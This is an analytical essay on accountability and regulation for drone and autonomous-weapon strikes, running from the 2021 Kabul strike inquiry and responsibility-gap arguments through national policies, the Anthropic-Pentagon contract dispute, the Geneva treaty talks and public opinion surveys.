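He stressed that the strike had not been rushed, yet in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions are partly true. The Americans had watched the car for eight hours, but they had watched it in that courtyard for only two minutes, and they failed to notice the people there.

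Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then spent 45 days on a second inquiry. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), gives his conclusions. He found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

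Said gave reporters some examples, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so it looked suspicious when one changed hands. The teams operating the drones could add context only by typing into a secure chat. Careful study of the video from two minutes before the launch shows signs of a child in the compound. Said thought that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike, according to Baldor (2021), in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*. He recommended placing someone with the strike team to challenge its conclusions. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* considers his proposals modest and notes that he limited them to urgent strikes in self-defence.

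He left punishment to the chain of command. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked two generals for recommendations, including McKenzie, who had declared himself fully responsible. Neither general proposed punishing anyone, and on 13 December the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, announced that Austin would not seek punishment either. In the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*, Kirby attributed the deaths to a breakdown in process and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership. He also said the generals had not advised against punishment, but had left it out of their recommendations.

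Steven Kwon, the founder of Ahmadi's organisation, called the decision shocking. Human Rights Watch (2021) urged Congress to use its oversight powers, including for strikes that had not made headlines. The family also hoped for money, but American condolence payments are discretionary (Verdict, *A Tragic Mistake*, 2021), so the relatives could not insist on one. In May 2023, The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) reported that the government had still not made the payment it had promised, and that some survivors were struggling in California.

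Human control does not by itself produce accountability. In Kabul, an inquiry could identify everyone who took part, question them under oath and replay what they had seen. A criminal case was always unlikely because the strike cell believed it was stopping a bomber. Discipline was possible, since negligence does not require bad intent. Sami Said, who led the inquiry, found neither negligence nor dereliction of duty, according to CBS News' *No troops will be charged in Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, but outsiders cannot check that finding because the report is classified.

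There is a reasonable argument for not punishing the strike cell. People who fear for their careers may hide mistakes that others could learn from, and it would be unfair to single out one analyst for an assumption the whole team shared. But if the process was at fault, somebody was in charge of it, and nobody answered for that either.

### The responsibility gap

Kabul had plenty of people who might have been held responsible, and the authorities chose not to punish them. Some philosophers make a stronger claim about machines that learn: there may be nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible, however determined the authorities are. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs as follows:

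1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour through experience after it has left the factory.
3. In time, neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control it well enough.
4. Some of the harm it does is therefore harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

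Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for wrongful deaths, and he argues that nobody can be when a machine chooses its own targets. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that the machine might choose badly. The commander is not to blame if the order did not determine which target the machine chose. The machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer, and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

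Both arguments suit some machines better than others. Sparrow has in mind a machine that acts for reasons of its own, which is far more than software that compares a picture with a category. Matthias assumes that the machine learns in the field, which engineers can prevent by fixing the software before launch. A weaker version of his point still holds, because fixed software can produce a result that nobody foresaw in a new situation. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that interactions between the parts of a complex system can produce behaviour that nobody programmed.

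The most common reply is that the commander who deploys the weapon is responsible. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats today's systems as tools and considers the person who activated one a better candidate for blame than the tool. The entry concedes that the gap argument is strongest when a machine acts unpredictably. People accept this kind of responsibility elsewhere. If an owner lets a dangerous dog loose in a park and it bites a child, people still blame the owner, who did not choose which child it would bite.

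The owner did wrong by taking the risk, and whether that is a crime depends on how large the risk was. A commander who knows that 68% of the vehicles the software flags will be civilian, and launches anyway, is at least reckless. If a drone attacks wrongly in 1% of missions, a commander who launches one drone has a 99% chance of no wrongful attack, and so is far from virtually certain of a wrongful death. For an official who approves 1,000 such missions, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. The official was almost certain that people would die wrongly but chose none of the attacks, while each commander chose a mission and could expect it to go well. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, which would leave a prosecutor with a weak case against both the official and the commanders.

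Others reply that the state is always responsible. This works well for the official's 1,000 missions, because nobody has to find the right individual and the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. But a state is responsible only for violations, and in Kabul the state's own inquiry concluded that there had been none. Payments from the treasury also do little to deter careless commanders.

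A third reply is that ordinary warfare already has such gaps in responsibility. Shells fall short, intelligence turns out to be wrong, and often nobody is held to account. This has some force against Sparrow, because a good deal of war fought by people would also fail his standard, but it is a poor reason to add new gaps. It also conflates two situations, since an inquiry could and did judge people's conduct in Kabul, while in Sparrow's case there would be nobody to judge.

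### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that the wrong person will take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation that built it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling because of automation. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish objects to accounts of the crash that consider only those errors.

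The supervisor who has 15 seconds to veto an attack could easily be blamed in this way. After a wrongful attack, the log will show that the supervisor saw the request and did not object, but not that a proper review takes a minute or who set the 15-second limit. Armed forces that insist "a human was in control" may unintentionally help build a case against the supervisor.

Elish's warning also makes the Kabul decision more defensible than its critics allow. By punishing nobody, Austin at least did not make a scapegoat of the sensor operator. On her argument, he should have looked higher up, at the people who designed a process in which the drone teams could raise doubts only by chat.

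### Which replies fit which missions

A remotely piloted strike creates no responsibility gap, because the people who chose the target are known. If nobody answers for a wrongful death, the cause is weak evidence or a lack of will.

A strike on fixed coordinates also leaves no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, because the drone made no choice. The commander can be held answerable for the choice of target and the decision to launch on old information. If the mistake lies in a database that many people maintained over many years, it makes more sense to hold the state answerable, because no single clerk or planner did enough wrong to bear full responsibility for the death.

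In operator-designated homing, responsibility should be divided at the point where the link failed. The operator answers for the marked vehicle, and whoever allowed the drone to continue alone answers for the risk that it would switch to another target. Elish's warning is also most pressing here, because the operator's name is in the log and the other person's may not be.

Of the four missions, the gap argument applies only to on-board target selection, and only to part of the problem there. The commander answers for foreseeable mistakes, such as striking a lorry carrying pipes if tests had shown that the software confuses such lorries with launchers. For a mistake that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, only the state could be held answerable, or the maker if the law allowed a claim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants both the state and the maker to bear more of the responsibility.

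Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to close the gap by defining control in terms of responsibility. They drew on a theory that people are responsible for what they do through a process that is their own and responds to reasons (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). They hold that a weapon is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understood it. The fixed-coordinate strike is easy to trace to a person, but the drone cannot respond to the shepherds' presence, which is a strong reason not to strike. Traceability is therefore worth having, but it would not have saved them. Searching software might respond to a few such reasons, for instance by avoiding a vehicle marked with a red cross, but its choice of target is much harder to trace to anyone.

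### Records an investigator needs

| Record | What it can establish | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Target approval | Who approved the target, when, and on what pictures and estimates | When each person opened the file, and whether doubts sat in another system |
| Stored route and mission settings | The destination or search area, time limits, and the response to a lost link | Whether this is the copy loaded on the aircraft or a later edit |
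| Software version | Which program and match threshold the aircraft carried | Whether anyone had changed it since the last tests and legal review |
| Sensor data | What the aircraft detected and what people could see | Whether the video is complete and at full quality |
| Link log | When people could still have intervened | Whether the link carried pictures and commands, or only a position |
| Operator log | Marks, approvals, refusals, messages and speech | Whether it includes warnings sent by chat, radio or telephone |

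The records are most useful in combination, which requires synchronized clocks. In Kabul, the car arrived two minutes before the explosion. If the clocks on a video and a chat log differ by 90 seconds, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a warning about a child came before or after the launch.

The record of each strike needs a separate entry for software. The Cove suggests that units record which model made a recommendation, its confidence score, what people did to verify the recommendation, and any known problem with the model's training data. Engineers need the exact version of the model to rerun it on the surviving images and see whether it makes the same match. A high confidence score would not prove that the object was a launcher.

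A one-way drone with no link sends back no pictures, so some records of its flight will never exist. Its owners therefore have to copy the route, settings and software before launch and keep the copies where anyone later investigated cannot alter them. If they kept no copy, the investigator should ask who decided that and treat the decision as part of the conduct under review. The investigator should first request the records likely to disappear soonest. Systems may overwrite video and chat within days or weeks, while a signed target folder can stay in an archive for years.

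## National policies and treaty proposals

Armed forces are most likely to keep the records an investigator needs, and to have a person choose each target, if a rule requires them to. Whoever drafts such a rule must decide which weapons it covers, which decision it reserves for a person, and whether it binds governments that would rather ignore it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so an operator who sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected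 a target.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, triggers a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target, and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), an explainer from the Turkish news outlet Anews, describes autonomous weapons in much the same way.

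A UN expert group has been working on a definition of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 its members agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The group's 2024 and 2025 working drafts covered weapons that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. Anews's report on the agreed elements mentions only selecting and engaging, so anyone relying on them would need to check whether the agreed text still includes "identify".

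The definitions apply to the four reference missions as follows:

| Mission | US directive | Red Cross | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted strike | Not autonomous | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fixed-coordinate strike | Semi-autonomous, because people selected the target | Not covered, because people chose the target and the place | Not covered, because people selected the target |
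| Operator-designated homing | Semi-autonomous, if the drone keeps to the marked object | Not covered, on the same condition | Probably not covered, but arguable if the text includes "identify" |
| On-board target selection | Autonomous, even with a supervisor who can override it | Covered | Covered |

A strike on fixed coordinates is not autonomous under any of the three definitions, because they are meant to cover machines that choose targets. A treaty based on any of them would therefore not restrict a Shahed that flies for five hours to a stored point, however old the information behind the strike. The ordinary law of war would still apply, but a government could repeat the strike on the school in Minab without breaking a promise never to use autonomous weapons.

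Operator-designated homing is semi-autonomous under the American directive, which lists homing in on a selected target as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. If the drone loses the marked vehicle behind some trees and its software is allowed to look for a similar one, the mission comes under all three definitions. The word "identify" could also cover ordinary homing, because the software finds the marked vehicle again in every image, and some states might call that identifying a target without human intervention. Others would reply that the operator identified the vehicle by marking it.

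The American line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear in places. The Department of Defense counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous even though they look for their target after launch. Their crews must follow procedures that make it likely the missile's sensor will find only the selected targets when it switches on, but the department does not specify how small the search area must be. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If the drones can't tell these tanks from others of the same model, the human choice of that formation no longer determines what they hit.

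Classification can also depend on settings and orders. Just Security reports that the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator has to approve each attack. The hardware is the same either way, so an investigator would need to know how the unit was using the drone that day.

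Drafters also have to decide whether to cover mines, which the Pentagon's directive excludes but the Red Cross definition is broad enough to include. The word "lethal", which the UN group uses for the weapons it discusses, could also create a loophole. Ukrainian investigators believe that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was aiming at a propane tank, and its owners might argue that a weapon aimed at objects is not lethal. A careful text would state that it covers weapons aimed at objects.

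### Which human decision the rule protects

Once drafters have defined the weapons, they still have to state what people must do. Three possible duties lead to very different results:

| Duty | Remotely piloted strike | Fixed-coordinate strike | Operator-designated homing | On-board target selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person selects each target | Met | Met | Met, if the drone keeps to the marked object | Not met |
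| A person can stop the attack until just before impact | Met | Not met | Not met once the link fails | Met only with a link and an attentive supervisor |
| A person checks the target within an hour of impact | Met | Met only if the flight is short enough | Met | Not met, because nobody knows the target |

Requiring a human to select each target would directly address the fear of machines choosing whom to kill, but it would still permit strikes based on old information. Requiring that a human be able to stop a strike after launch would prohibit fixed-coordinate strikes by aircraft that cannot be recalled. Without an exception for short flight times, it would also prohibit artillery. The United States has raised a similar objection to "meaningful human control".

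The duty to check the target shortly before impact would have applied in Minab, where the missiles flew for only a short time but the target data were years out of date. A force that wants to hit 1,000 targets in a day would need 1,000 recent checks, and commanders without enough analysts would have to strike fewer targets. That limit is a burden on commanders but also a reason to adopt the duty, since the officials who described the Minab strike said the number of targets had left little time for review.

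Most official policies don't specify which decision a human must make. According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group. Australia did not join them. Just Security reports that American diplomats defended their flexible wording in 2016 by saying that the right amount of human judgment depends on the surroundings. A ship's gun firing at incoming missiles does need a different rule from a drone over a town. But an investigator will find it hard to show that a commander broke a rule requiring only what is "appropriate".

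### The American directive and its revision

A 2012 Pentagon directive set the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase undefined. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not prohibit autonomous weapons, though most of them must pass a senior review.

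Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claims that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive doesn't use that phrase, and much of it explains how to approve weapons that attack without further input from an operator. In Just Security's reading, the United States does not currently authorise offensive weapons of this kind, but it notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied using any.

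On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and prioritized fast adoption over caution, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The new memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

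The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive could be found in public by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the latest available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without releasing it. That would have a precedent, since according to NDTV it approved its new targeting doctrine in April without an announcement. It is therefore unclear which version of the directive was in force for American strikes after early September.

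Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the hurried update in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that badly tested weapons could kill American troops and allied civilians. He also warned that an enemy could trick such a weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American forces, in the hope that its government would close its bases or airspace to them. Gallego asked whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has any staff working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter. He told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war.

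Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to reject a drone that might attack their own troops. They lose less when it kills civilians in an enemy country, so their interest in reliability may protect those civilians less. Horowitz still wants Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

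KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The Pentagon office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

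The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so answers from ten of them can't show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. Still, the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible AI strategy, and three people could hardly supply the expertise the officials said they needed.

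### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can limit the military use of their products by contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the most advanced AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's supporters can argue that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight, and Anthropic's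 can reply that a manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. The contract was stricter than American policy, because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its review. Under "any lawful use", the only remaining limits would be the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which the White House ordered it to revise a few months later. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

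### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time, and its deputy secretary can waive the review. A law would be harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the review process into law, though it also urges the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the bill's main requirements are that operators can supervise the weapon, intervene, and end its attack, and that the weapon has fail-safes that allow manual control and records how it selects targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses.

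If Congress adopted these terms and officials read them literally, a drone that selects its own target without a data link would not meet them, because nobody could supervise it. Officials might argue that a time limit set before launch counts as a way to end the attack, so Congress would need to settle this in the final text. The record-keeping duty would greatly help investigators if the records survived the drone's destruction.

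The bill would also forbid AI from deciding whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. According to NOTUS, the bill does not explain what human judgment should look like. It would rely heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the autumn, the contents of the final law were still uncertain.

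Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned Pentagon headquarters for drone warfare, on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A legal guide in the National Law Review explains that the president can create the command and then notify Congress, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law.

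The command could cover all four reference missions, since its task is to build up uncrewed forces of every kind. It would have to follow the current directive's review rules, but its leaders would also be under pressure to bring drones into service quickly. The Senate bill includes a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests. If Congress grants that authority while the independent testing office shrinks, the people who want a weapon soonest will have more influence over whether it passes its tests.

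### Britain

British policy calls for "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement", wording that The Cove takes from the framework *Ambitious, safe, responsible*. A Ministry of Defence rulebook of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight".

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by June 2026 British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This argument supports automated defences against fast weapons better than it supports British drones that select targets on the ground. Omand, the former intelligence chief, has also changed his view and now accepts letting machines choose targets within set limits.

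Britain could make much of this change without rewriting its published policy. "Context-appropriate" involvement might mean that a person approves every attack in a town but only sets the search area at sea. Observers should therefore look at the orders given to units as well as the policy.

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that could understand higher-level intent. No weapon could do that, so under this definition Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned or was likely to buy. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of other governments.

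### China and Russia

In a 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks, China described the weapons of concern by five features. They are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons with these features. It would permit but regulate the use of "acceptable" weapons, which people can suspend at any time.

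China's proposal would ban almost nothing if a weapon must have all five features. The drone searching the valley for launchers may have no link, so nobody can stop it. But if engineers locked its software before launch, it does not learn, and its makers would deny that it attacks regardless of the target. It would not be "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. The proposal therefore leaves this drone in neither group, although many other governments worry about this kind of weapon.

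Russia has argued in its papers for the talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. It also argues that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than people and make fewer mistakes. In 2019 it defined them as fully autonomous unmanned devices, "other than ordnance", that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. Russia could exclude a one-way attack drone as ordnance because it explodes on its target. It could also argue that programming the route beforehand counts as involvement of an operator. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia might therefore fall outside this definition, even if its software chose the target.

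### The review conference in Geneva

At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal status, according to Anews. A binding protocol remains possible, but the parties have not committed to one.

Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties agreed on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the mandate with the word "elaborate". The experts may do much the same drafting under any of these verbs, but in 2028 a government that dislikes the result can say that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty.

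Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, LB.ua reports, although its forces are under heavy pressure to automate their drones. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

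Supporters of a treaty want clear limits on autonomous weapons before they become common. The Red Cross argues that the weapons' effects are hard to predict and contain, making it difficult to protect civilians as the law requires. The organization wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The UN human rights office worries about accountability, and about armed groups and criminals acquiring weapons that hunt people. Federico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

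The United States and Russia have long argued at the talks that a new treaty is unnecessary because the law of war already applies to every weapon. The law does apply, but Article 57 does not specify whether a person must choose each target, and governments disagree about whether the existing rules imply such a requirement. The United States has also argued that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and save civilians. A treaty could accommodate this argument by permitting autonomous weapons in places without civilians, as the Red Cross proposal might.

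A ban on owning drones that search for their own targets would be very hard to verify. An inspector who finds a camera and a small computer in a drone can't tell whether it follows a vehicle its operator has marked or searches for one itself, and a software update could turn one kind into the other. A rule about their use would be easier to enforce, because investigators can demand records after a strike and sometimes examine wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

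The supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement that Anews quotes. The convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states do not belong to it. A majority in the General Assembly can start negotiations even if Russia and the United States object.

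Governments took a similar course with anti-personnel mines. When talks under the convention produced only partial limits, a group of states negotiated a full ban outside it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they felt threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could set a standard for its members and put some pressure on others, but it would not bind the states that launch most of the drones.

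### What the public accepts

Campaigners for a treaty often appeal to public opinion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite pictures to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

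That fully autonomous system had the lowest average rating in every country. The average was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89), where officials are considering looser rules. In the other eight countries, people were neutral or mildly favourable on average.

General views about AI predicted people's answers better than moral objections did. People rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average for each extra point, on a seven-point scale, in how much they thought AI benefits society. Each extra point of willingness to use military force added 0.17. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions rated the six uses overall almost the same as everyone else did, but were clearly less willing to accept the fully autonomous system.

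Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may think their country needs the technology because its rivals will have it. The survey can't test that explanation. It also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have much closer experience of war.

The survey's results are hard to apply to the four reference missions. The question about the autonomous system described a defence against enemy units on a battlefield and did not mention civilians. People might have answered differently about a drone choosing among lorries in a valley. None of the six questions described a drone that flies for hours to a target chosen by people, so the survey can't show whether the public would consider choosing the target before launch enough human control.
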